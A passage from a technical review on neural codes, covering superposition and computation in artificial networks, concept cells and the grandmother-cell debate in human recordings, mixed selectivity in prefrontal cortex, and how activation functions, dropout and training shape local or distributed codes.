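| Sparse optimization, such as basis pursuit | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact recovery; suitable directions |
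| Any decoder | No general formula | Different inputs must produce different activity |

A threshold raised R² from 50% to nearly 100% for the unit that stored green and red, yet Garg and colleagues prove that thresholds hardly reduce the number of units (second row). These results are compatible because R² reflects average error, while the proof is about codes that must work for every input. The shared unit doesn't meet that requirement because it fails whenever both colours are present, but these failures hardly affect the average when both colours are rare.

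Even the linear map does better on average than in the worst case. If the active features' contributions have random signs, they partly cancel and add up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m, so the number of units only has to grow in proportion to k for a typical input. A network that can tolerate occasional errors may therefore store many more features than the guarantees suggest.

Features stored as directions aren't always "linearly accessible" to the next layer, although Elhage and colleagues wrote that they are. When the number of units is between k and k², every feature can have its own direction and basis pursuit can recover them all, but no single layer of threshold units can read them reliably. A search like basis pursuit takes many steps, so it is a more realistic tool for a researcher analysing recorded activity than for the network's next layer.

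### Why computing takes more units than storing

A layer usually has to compute new features as well as pass on old ones, for example by working out "green and square" from "green" and "square". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares how many units the two tasks need. Its network receives on-off features in superposition, with only a few active at once. For each of q pairs of features, the network has to compute whether both are present, and its outputs are also in superposition. Storing the q results takes a number of units proportional to log q, but computing them takes at least about √(q log q) units.

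The lower limit comes from counting the possible tasks. A single network design must handle any list of pairs, with only its weights changing between lists. The order matters because it determines which output stands for which pair, and q pairs can appear in q! orders. Each order needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(q!) bits, or roughly q log₂ q.

For a million pairs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. If m units connect to m others with eight-bit weights, the connections hold 8m² bits, so m must be at least about 1,520. Storing which one of the million results is true takes only 20 on-off units. Adding layers reduces the number of units needed per layer but not the total number of bits. Adler and Shavit therefore consider the number of weights a better guide than the number of units to how many features a network can compute. They also construct a network that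 comes close to the limit. It uses about √q × log q units and gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active.

The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute every possible list, and a single fixed task can need far fewer units. In 2024 Hänni and colleagues constructed a network that computes the conjunction of every pair of n features, even when the inputs are in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about √n units to compute roughly n²/2 conjunctions. The limit doesn't apply here because the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

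The simplest version of their construction extends the idea of a conjunctive unit. Each input feature has its own input unit. Each ReLU unit receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its features are present. To detect green squares, a readout averages all the ReLU units that receive both green and square. Other pairs of active features also switch on some of these units, but when few features are active, the average stays close to the right answer.

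Such constructions may need enormous numbers of features before they save anything. The width in this version grows as the eighth power of log n, and (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features.

A network that needs many arbitrary combinations of features will therefore run out of units to compute them long before it runs out of units to store them. *Compressed Computation* infers that networks are under strong pressure to compute with as few units as possible, but that doesn't establish that training finds ways to do so.

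### Do small trained networks compute this way?

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two units per feature, so 40 units can cover only 20 features. Each unit handled one feature when features were common and many when features were very rare.

In one intermediate case, two features shared a unit. The unit received the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −½, and its output weights for them were ½ and 2. The first feature therefore interfered strongly with the second, but the second barely affected the first. Another unit suppressed the second output whenever the first feature would have raised it, and the ReLU at the output set the negative result to zero.

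Later evidence of the same ability on a different task didn't hold up. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it was using the same units for several features. Bhagat and colleagues then found that a connection around the hidden layer had changed the task by mixing small amounts of the other features into each target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

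Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that connection and varied the loss. Each feature was active 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Under the fourth power, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of ½, compared with four under squared error, so leaving a feature out is penalized more heavily. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, produced the same kind of solution.

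The network had learned a code in which each feature switches on five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit serves 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets of units identify the features, the researchers took the activity levels produced by one feature and placed them on the units belonging to another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was the one for the second feature. When they replaced all the weights with three numbers and the list of which units belong to which feature, the loss rose by only about 13%.

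The loss of the solution that ignores half the features was about 28 times as high as this network's. The loss raises each error to the fourth power, so multiplying every error by 2.3 would have the same effect. Because its features share units, the network also systematically underestimates active features, which limits interference with inactive ones. Still, the regular code and the swapping test are good evidence that this network computes in superposition.

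Results from other tasks provide some support. A network that Gibson trained in 2026 to identify which inputs are active learned a similar code. Adler and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in networks trained on pairs of features, the signs of the weights matched part of the method Adler and Shavit had constructed. All these networks are small, with known features and one or two layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks learn such codes, and whether they learn the error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues use to stop interference from building up over many steps.

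## Which codes do brains use?

The clearest evidence on how human brains represent whole objects comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in these patients for a week or more to find where their seizures begin. During that time, researchers can show the patients pictures and record from individual neurons. Many of the electrodes are in the *medial temporal lobe*, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory.

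### Neurons that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and the researchers noted which ones made a neuron respond. They then ran 21 test sessions of about 89 pictures, with three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

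The recordings contained 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 combined the activity of several neighbouring neurons. Only 132 signals responded to any picture, and these responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

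To rule out chance, the researchers measured how well a threshold on each signal separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others. They then repeated the measurement with 99 random groups of pictures. For 51 of the 132 signals, the real group gave a better separation than every random group. Eight of these 51 responded to two people, or to a person and an object.

Neurons like these are now called *concept cells*. One interpretation is that they are grandmother cells, which would make the code for people and things local. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) instead describes the code as distributed and sparse, which is also Quian Quiroga's view. On this view, each neuron helps to represent several things, but any one thing activates only a small share of the neurons.

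The patterns aren't arbitrary under either reading. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 signals from 25 patients as they looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*). A decoder trained on some members of a category also recognized members that weren't in its training data. That requires members of the same category to have related patterns, which a dense code wouldn't provide.

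Some neurons that seem to stand for a person may also respond to the person's features. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 3,581 neurons from 19 patients, including neurons that encode visual features shared by different faces. Such a neuron could respond to several similar-looking people. Shared visual features can't explain a response to a written name, but only eight of the 132 signals in the 2005 study responded selectively to both a person and that person's name.

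### How many other things would such a neuron respond to?

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the share of all familiar things that activates a typical neuron. Call this share a. Before any pictures, they treated every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to s of S pictures, the probability of each value becomes proportional to

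aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

They extended this formula to whole sessions with many neurons and applied it to 1,425 signals from 11 patients. Their average estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.54% of the things a person recognizes, with a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, one picture would activate about 5 million.

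Waydo and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and partly because the pictures showed things the patients knew well. Their assumption that all neurons have the same a is also a problem. With a at 0.54%, their model predicts about 16 responsive signals per session, but the recordings had about eight. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9). This suggests that some neurons respond to many things and others to very few. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin (2006) allow for such differences and conclude that grandmother cells could store information efficiently, but only alongside other neurons with a distributed code.

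A strict version of the grandmother-cell hypothesis, in which each neuron responds to exactly one thing, predicts far fewer responsive neurons than researchers find. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and sees pictures of 100 of them. Each neuron then has a 0.5% chance of responding to one of the pictures, so researchers recording 47 signals per session should find a responsive neuron about once every four sessions. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found about six responsive signals in every session, more than 20 times as many. They had chosen pictures that were likely to work, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* raises the same difficulty. Having several neurons for each thing wouldn't help, since each neuron would still have only a 0.5% chance of matching a picture.

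Waydo and colleagues mention one possible solution, which is that the neurons belong to a memory system that tracks only a few hundred things at a time. If it tracked 300, a neuron with a = 0.54% would respond to one or two of them.

### The localist reply

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defends a weaker hypothesis. He argued in 2009, and again in 2017, that the recordings fit localist models. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he claims only that some neurons represent familiar people, objects and words. As in Page's definition, such a neuron can also respond weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies what the neuron represents when its firing passes a threshold. On this view, the 50 to 150 things could be one person and many weaker matches. Similarly, in a model of reading with a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words, each unit responds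 to about 50 words.

This version is also consistent with an experiment often taken to refute grandmother cells. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that neurons in monkeys' visual cortex each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and that the responses of about 200 neurons were enough to identify a face. Bowers objects that the monkeys had never met the people in the pictures. No localist theory predicts a dedicated neuron for an unfamiliar face, so finding none is only weak evidence against dedicated neurons for familiar faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection to such studies in general in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

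An older argument for distributed codes is also weaker than it looks. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and extended the results to larger sets of simulated faces. They estimated that N neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50% accuracy, which is 12 faces for five neurons and 48 for ten. They took this exponential growth as evidence of a distributed code. But Page got the same pattern from a simulated network with a unit for each familiar face. A neuron for your great-aunt responds more to your grandmother than to a wrestler, so it helps distinguish those two even though it represents neither. Several such neurons together can distinguish many faces.

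### Why 100 pictures can't settle the matter

The two readings predict different things about a neuron's full list of responses. If the neuron is localist, one familiar thing produces a stronger response than any other, and similar things produce the weaker responses. If the code is sparse and distributed, several unrelated things can produce equally strong responses.

A session with 100 pictures is too small to show how many things a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to 108 unrelated things out of 20,000, which is 0.54%. If 100 things are chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that they include none of the 108, a 32% chance that they include exactly one, and a 10% chance that they include two or more. So among neurons like this that responded at all, about three-quarters would seem to respond to only one thing. Researchers also can't assume that the picture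 with the strongest response shows the thing the neuron responds to most strongly, because the chance that this thing is among the 100 is only 0.5%. Showing all 20,000 things six times each for one second, as in the 2005 study, would take 33 hours without breaks, and the neurons within reach of an electrode can change within a few hours.

In their 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland made the general point that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They also corrected his suggestion that the estimated 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. The estimate counts distinct things, so a neuron that responds to one thing out of U responds to a fraction a = 1/U of them. Even at a = 0.2%, U is at most 500, far fewer things than a person can recognize. This rules out the suggestion for memory as a whole, but not for a system that tracks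 only a few hundred things at once.

They also distinguish a neuron's responses from the knowledge stored in a network. In the interactive activation model, the word "time" activates several letter units, but only the connections to one word unit encode the fact that this string is a word. Removing that unit removes the model's knowledge of the word. A complete list of responses might therefore not show where the knowledge is stored. A more direct test would silence the neurons that respond most strongly to one person and check whether recognition fails for that person alone, but this debate has not included such an experiment in people.

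### What would count as one thing?

Plaut and McClelland's main objection would remain even with perfect recordings. A localist theory has to specify which things get their own neurons. A grandmother is an easy case, but people also recognize tulips on a table and pieces of toast at breakfast, and they encounter each piece of toast only once. A neuron for toast in general would treat all pieces alike, even when their differences matter. Neurons for particular kinds of toast would have the same problem, because pieces of the same kind also differ. If every remembered piece had its own neuron, recognizing a new piece would depend on many of those neurons together, so the knowledge would no longer be local.

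Bowers replied that a localist theory of familiar things requires a neuron for a particular tulip only if the person can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough, and neurons at lower levels of the visual system represent the details. This answers the objection that there aren't enough neurons, but it makes the localist theory less distinctive, because the brain would need a local code for familiar categories and a compositional one for the details of each example.

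The disagreement is also partly about words. Roy (2017) argues in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* that the brain has no distributed codes because recordings show sparse activity. He counts a code as distributed only if many of its units are active. Plaut and McClelland reject that requirement. In their approach, a network can learn distributed patterns with many or few active units, depending on the task.

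On the evidence so far, the medial temporal lobe has a very sparse code with some highly selective neurons. Without further assumptions, a sparse distributed code fits both the frequency of responses and the fact that some neurons respond to two things. A localist code fits these findings only if neurons give graded responses to similar things or if memory holds a small set of things, and the recordings don't rule out either possibility.

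### Neurons that mix variables

The *prefrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain, is important for planning and working memory. Many of its neurons don't respond to just one thing or variable, a property neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. In each trial a monkey saw one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and had to either recognize the sequence or recall it with eye movements. This gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, but more strongly in recognition trials than in recall trials. Its response to the object depended on the task, so its activity wasn't just the sum of an object signal and a task signal. This property is called *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, and a neuron that has it is a conjunctive unit.

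The researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two tasks, to see what this mixing contributed. A decoder could still determine the task from the population, because responses still differed between the tasks within particular conditions. Someone who looked only at averages would have concluded that these neurons carried no information about the task.

Nonlinear mixing also raises the number of dimensions. Neurons that each represent only the first object, the second object or the task can span at most eight dimensions here, for the same reason that the eight-unit code for coloured shapes spans only seven. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimension by counting how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. The estimate reached the maximum of 24, while simulated neurons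 without mixing stayed below eight. By Cover's theorem, half of the sortings are already possible at 12 dimensions, so only a count close to the maximum shows that the dimension is 24. The 237 recorded neurons weren't enough to reach 24, so the researchers added artificial neurons made by swapping the object labels on real ones. The result therefore describes a larger population with similar responses.

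A local code with one neuron per condition would also have 24 dimensions, so high dimensionality doesn't require mixing. But the prefrontal patterns weren't sparse enough to be a local code, and the most selective neurons contributed little to the total dimensionality.

The error trials suggest that monkeys use these extra dimensions. Recall trials had 12 conditions, and the dimension of the neural activity was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly but much lower when they made mistakes. A decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys hadn't simply forgotten them. The gap in dimension remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Weak nonlinear mixing could have caused the mistakes, or lapses of attention might have caused both the weak mixing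 and the mistakes.

Experiments on mice steering through a virtual maze add causal evidence. The mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one, and the direction of the reward was the exclusive or of the two. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that accuracy depended on a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas, especially when the mice had to combine the cues. Some neurons in these areas responded to only one type of trial, which made the direction readable from relatively few neurons. The experiments show that the areas matter, but they didn't separately silence the neurons that mix the cues.

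### Can a code be both flexible and general?

Mixing variables lets a readout compute more functions, but conjunctive units don't help it generalize to new combinations. Brains might therefore face a trade-off between these two abilities. Silvia Bernardi and colleagues measured both in the same recordings in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020).

Monkeys learned how to respond to each of four pictures and whether a reward would follow. The rules switched without warning between two sets, called contexts, so there were eight conditions. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus and two areas of the frontal lobe, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

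*Cross-condition generalization performance* measures how well a linear decoder classifies conditions left out of its training. For context, researchers train the decoder to tell the contexts apart using some of the pictures, test it on the others, and average its accuracy over different choices of training pictures. For the coloured shapes, they could train a decoder to tell green from red on circles and squares, then test it on triangles and crosses. The compositional code scores 100%, and the local code scores 50%, which is chance.

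*Shattering dimensionality* measures how flexible a code is. For eight conditions, it is a linear decoder's average accuracy over all 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. The local code scores 100%. If the code instead has one unit for each of three two-valued variables, which together define the eight conditions, a linear decoder can separate only seven of the 35 divisions perfectly.

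All three areas scored above chance on both measures. Before the picture appeared, a decoder for context worked on conditions it had not been trained on, and linear decoders could also read many divisions of the conditions that matched no task variable.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let c be 1 for green and −1 for red, and let s be 1 for square and −1 for circle. Three units have activities c, s and e × c × s, where e sets how strongly the third unit mixes colour and shape. A widest-margin readout that learns colour from the two squares computes c + e × (third unit). For the circles, which it was not trained on, this gives 1 − e² for green and −1 + e² for red, so the readout is right whenever e is below 1. Any e above 0 also lets another readout separate green squares and red circles from red squares and green circles, which is impossible without the third unit.

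With e = 0.3, the colour readout scores the new objects at 0.91 and −0.91, only slightly closer to the boundary than the familiar ones at 1.09 and −1.09. The two groups that differ on the third unit are 0.6 apart on it, while the colours are 2 apart on the first unit, so noise would disrupt the flexible readout before the colour readout. At e = 1, all four patterns are equally far from one another, as in a local code, and the colour readout no longer generalizes.

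So a code can have both generalization and flexibility, but there is still a gradual trade-off, because stronger mixing makes unusual combinations easier to read through noise but weakens generalization. Bernardi and colleagues' results suggest that these areas have an intermediate code. But the monkeys had practised a task with only eight conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well brains combine the two abilities across thousands of objects.

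### The cost of firing

Brains also need energy to represent information. A neuron uses energy even when silent, and more when it fires. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996), William Levy and Robert Baxter asked which level of activity gives the most information per unit of energy. A neuron conveys the most information if it is active half the time, but a lower level is more efficient when firing takes a lot of energy.

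As an illustration, suppose that firing costs 100 times as much as staying silent, and that neurons are independent.

| Share of neurons active | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron (silent = 1) | Bits per 100 units of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.54% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The most efficient share of active neurons is 3.3%, which gives about two and a half times as much information for the same energy as 50%. The estimate for the medial temporal lobe, 0.54%, is also more efficient than 50%, but it is lower than energy efficiency alone would predict. It would be the most efficient share only if a firing neuron used about 960 times as much energy as a silent one. Energy efficiency doesn't seem to fully explain activity in the visual cortex either. In recordings from three successive visual areas, neurons didn't become more selective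 from one area to the next, and they fired more during a difficult task than estimates of the energy limit predicted.

### Overwriting old memories

Another advantage of sparse patterns is that new learning disturbs old memories less. Suppose a readout gives the wrong output for the green square, and learning corrects it by changing the weights of all active units equally. In the local code, only the green square's weight changes. In the dense code, the green square is 1011, so each of its three active units contributes a third of the correction. The black cross, 1010, shares two of those units, so its output shifts by two-thirds of the correction even if it was already right.

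When patterns are random and a share p of the units is active in each, the shift for an old memory averages p times the correction. The shift is half the correction when 50% of the units are active and about 1/185 of it when 0.54% are active.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in sparse patterns, while the cortex learns gradually in overlapping patterns that help it generalize. Their theory addresses how the brain can learn new things without losing old knowledge. In one of their examples, a network that has learned about several birds is then taught about penguins, which swim but don't fly. Training it only on penguins damages what it had learned about other birds. Mixing the new facts with old ones slows learning but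 preserves the earlier knowledge.

More recent recordings fit this theory's account of the hippocampus. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding only in the hippocampus. It found them for items that people later remembered and that had made initially quiet neurons fire more during learning, but not for forgotten items.

But avoiding interference doesn't require a fully local code. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, trained networks to pair random inputs with random outputs, so similar inputs often needed very different outputs. They tested 36 combinations of input density, network size and training set size, and none produced a localist unit. However, networks that have to hold several words at once do develop some localist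 units.

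## How do architecture and training shape the code?

Some choices affect a network's code much more than the network and training-set sizes that Vankov and Bowers varied. One is the *activation function*, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its activity. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024), Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky changed this rule and got three different codes for the same task.

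### One task, three codes

Their simplest task has three classes. The first contains half of the training examples, and the others contain a quarter each. The input patterns are at right angles to one another and are assigned to classes at random, so examples of the same class have no feature in common. Networks with a few hundred hidden units per layer have to learn the class of each example.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe each unit by the classes that activate it. For example, a 1-1-0 unit is active for the first two classes but not for the third.

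- *Linear* units, whose activity is simply their summed input, developed an *analog code*. Every unit responds to every class, more strongly to some than to others.
- *Sigmoidal* units, whose activity rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, developed a *redundant code*, in which large groups of units share the same response. One network had 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 units, plus a few 1-1-1 units.
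- ReLU units developed a *sparse code*. Out of 500 units, three became very active, each for one class, and the activity of the others hardly depended on the class.

The sparse code is local for classes. In the redundant code, only the first class activates both the 1-1-0 and the 1-0-1 units, so a later layer can identify it from that combination. This is the intersection of sets that Hinton and colleagues described. The analog code resembles the rotated code for green and square, in which no unit represents just one feature but a readout can easily recover each feature.

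The similarities between activation patterns are much the same in all three networks. With two classes, for instance, each class could activate a different single unit or a different half of the units. Either way, examples of the same class have matching patterns, and the patterns for different classes don't overlap. A method that compares only similarities therefore can't distinguish these codes.

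### Why the hidden units have to change

These codes appear only if training changes the hidden units substantially, and that depends on how the network scales its output. If hidden unit i has activity hᵢ and output weight aᵢ, the output for one class is

(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N) / N

If the hidden activities are random with respect to the classes, the products have random signs and mostly cancel. With N = 10,000, their sum is typically about √N, or 100. Dividing by √N would leave an output of about 1, and the network could fit the data while hardly changing its hidden units. Researchers call such networks *lazy*. Dividing by N would leave an output of about 0.01. For the output to reach 1, most of the products must have the same sign, so training has to align the hidden activities with the output weights. Very large output weights could also raise the output to 1, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky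 prevented this with a penalty that became stricter as the training set grew.

A rough calculation shows why the activation function matters. Suppose there are 100 units, the products of their activities and output weights have to add up to 100, and training penalizes the squares of the weights into and out of each unit. A ReLU unit's activity grows in proportion to its incoming weights, so one unit can supply the whole sum with an activity of 10 and an output weight of 10, for a penalty of 10² + 10² = 200. Sharing the sum among 100 units, each with an activity and an output weight of 1, gives the same penalty. But a sigmoidal unit's activity can't exceed 1, so one unit would need an output weight of 100, which adds 10,000 to the penalty. A hundred sigmoidal units need output weights of only 1, which add a total of 100.

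This explains why sigmoidal units share the information about the classes, but for ReLU units it leaves a tie between sharing that information and concentrating it in a few units. The full theory breaks this tie because it covers all the weight settings that fit the data, weighted by the penalty. In a typical setting, a few ReLU units carry nearly all the information about the classes.

The code depends on the target outputs as well as the activation function. The sigmoidal network with four kinds of unit was trained to output 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. Lowering the target for the other classes to 0.1 produced six kinds of unit: three that responded to a single class and three that responded to two.

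Swapping all the connections of two hidden units doesn't change a network's output, so every solution has equally good counterparts with the units' roles exchanged. Training settles on one of these solutions. In the last hidden layer, sigmoidal and ReLU units can't then gradually exchange roles, because every path from one arrangement to another passes through weights that fit the data badly. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. When simulations continued training with added noise, these units kept responding to the same classes, while the weights of linear units kept drifting. In sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, first-layer units did exchange roles, but the overall set of responses stayed the same.

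The same three codes appeared when the networks were trained on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The codes largely carried over to images outside the training set. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was harder. With 100 photographs from three classes, a sigmoidal network had a redundant code for its training images, but the code disappeared on new images and the network classified them badly. With 50,000 photographs, ten classes and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, accuracy on new images reached 45% and the code partly carried over. An orderly code on the training data is therefore weak evidence that a network generalizes.

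The linear networks give another reason for caution. Their hidden units clearly learned the classes, but their average predictions were identical to those of a network with random hidden features. With learned features, the predictions only varied less around that average.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think other researchers missed these codes because, in practice, weight penalties rarely depend on the size of the training set. The added noise matters less, since networks trained without it also developed sparse or redundant codes.

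### Local units in ordinary small networks

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used more conventional training and systematically varied the data and the network. They describe their study as the first such survey of networks without feedback connections.

Each input consisted of 500 bits and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were on in every input from that class, and the other 450 bits were random. In the standard set-up, a network with one layer of sigmoidal hidden units learned 500 inputs, 50 per class. The target output for each class was a distributed pattern of 50 bits, half of them on.

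A hidden unit counted as local if its lowest activity for inputs in one class was more than 0.05 above its highest activity for any other input. Bowers and colleagues used the same measure of selectivity for letter detectors, but with a threshold of 0.5. Most of the local units scored well above the 0.05 threshold. If 500 inputs were ranked at random, the probability that a given 50 would all rank highest is about 4 in 10⁷⁰, so even a small gap is very unlikely to arise by chance.

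Between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local. Networks with 1,000 hidden units had the most local units, though the share was highest in networks with 500. Gale and colleagues suggest that local units use limited capacity efficiently and that very wide layers have enough spare capacity to do without them. ReLU networks had slightly more local units, and the peak occurred at a smaller width.

The data also affected how many local units developed. Networks had more of them when there were fewer examples per class, and many more when only a ninth of the random bits were on instead of a third. With so few random bits on, any two members of the same class were more alike than any two members of different classes. Randomly switching off bits in each class's block made local units rarer. They disappeared when about 40% of the block was off, even though the share of active bits in the block was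 still nearly twice that in the rest of the input. This fits with Vankov and Bowers finding no localist units, since their random pairs shared no feature that such a unit could detect.

Networks with ten output units, one for each class, learned very few local units in the hidden layer. Gale and colleagues infer that a network needs only a few local units, in any layer, so it learns fewer in the hidden layer when the output layer already provides them. They therefore expect few local units in the last hidden layer of deep networks. But van Meegen and Sompolinsky found units for single classes in that layer of their ReLU networks, which also had one output per class. The strict weight penalty may explain the difference, but neither study isolated its effect.

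In another experiment, researchers trained at least 220 networks at each level of *dropout*, which temporarily removes a random share of the units at each training step.

| Hidden units removed at each step | Average number of local units | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 21 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 35 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 74 | 0–125 |

Gale and colleagues argue that local units protect a network against dropout. If dropout removes 20% of the units, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information, but a given local unit is unaffected 80% of the time, and having several copies makes it more likely that at least one survives. This can't be the whole explanation at 90% dropout. An average of 74 local units for ten classes gives about seven copies per class, and all seven would be missing in 0.9⁷, or 48%, of training steps, so the other units must also carry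 information about the class. At the levels people normally use, 20% to 50%, dropout hardly changed the number of local units.

In a small network, unlike in a brain, researchers can record every unit's response to every input in the data set. The study shows conclusively that ordinary training sometimes produces local units. It provides much less evidence about how common they are elsewhere, because every class had a built-in block of bits that made it easy to recognize. A unit that detects this block is local for a class, but it is also just a feature detector. The researchers also didn't remove the local units to test how much the networks relied on them.

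### Why reuse can be faster than separation

Many units in both studies responded to several classes. Limited space is one reason for such mixing. Another is that it can speed up learning, as *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found.

Their network received an item and one of three contexts, each with its own input unit, and had to output the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. A modular solution would reserve a group of hidden units for each context. The network had more than enough ReLU units for this, and no training penalty favoured or discouraged it.

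One group of hidden units was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two of them. No unit became specific to one context. With four or five contexts, one group was again active in all of them, and for each context there was another group that was active in every context except that one.

It may seem odd that groups like these can produce a property that belongs to only one context. Suppose an output should be 1 for a green square in context 1 and 0 in the others. The group that is always active can supply the average, 1/3, and the other groups can correct it:

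| Group | Contribution | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Silent in context 1 | −2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Silent in context 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Silent in context 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The groups give the right answer only when summed. Recordings of single units would show mixed selectivity, but the mixing follows a simple pattern.

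To explain why training arrives at this plan, Jarvis and colleagues compared the ReLU network with networks in which the designer decides in advance which groups are on for each input. Within a group everything is linear, which makes learning simple enough to calculate. Let b be the strength of the connections into and out of a group for one pattern in the data, and let s measure how strongly that pattern links the group's inputs to the correct outputs across the training set. As long as b is small,

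db/dt ≈ s × b

so b grows exponentially, and doubling s halves the time it takes to reach a given size. Inputs for which a group is off add nothing to its s. For properties that apply in every context, a group active in two contexts therefore has about twice the s of a group active in one, and the group that is always active has the highest s of all.

The advantage is less obvious for properties that change with the context. Jarvis and colleagues proved that a single hidden layer could use only a few kinds of grouping on this task, and they ruled out all but two as slower. In simulations of those two, groups active in two contexts learned faster than groups active in one, and their error matched the ReLU network's throughout training.

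The code that is fastest to learn isn't always a shared one. In another task, the answer is the exclusive or of two inputs, but a third input also separates the two answers by a gap of 2Δ, so a linear boundary is enough whenever Δ is above zero. When Δ was below about 0.82, the network still behaved as if it had a separate group of units for each of the four examples, which amounts to a local code, because it learned faster that way. With a wider gap, it behaved as if it had one group for each answer.

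With a second hidden layer, the units of the first layer were active for every input and the second layer had the familiar groups, but learning now varied between runs. The analysis depends on small initial weights and on tasks that need only a few groups. If a realistic network had thousands of groups, they would be as hard to interpret as its individual units. An added constraint, such as a limit on energy, could also change which code the network learns.

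### Units that mix features by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) explains how the random weights at the start of training can cause one unit to represent several features, even when the network has more than enough units to represent each feature separately.

Each feature starts out activating some units slightly more than others, and training strengthens the connections that already help. If a penalty also favours sparse activity, a single unit wins. In a simple model, the size of a feature's weight w to one unit grows at a rate of roughly

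(1 − L²)|w| − λ

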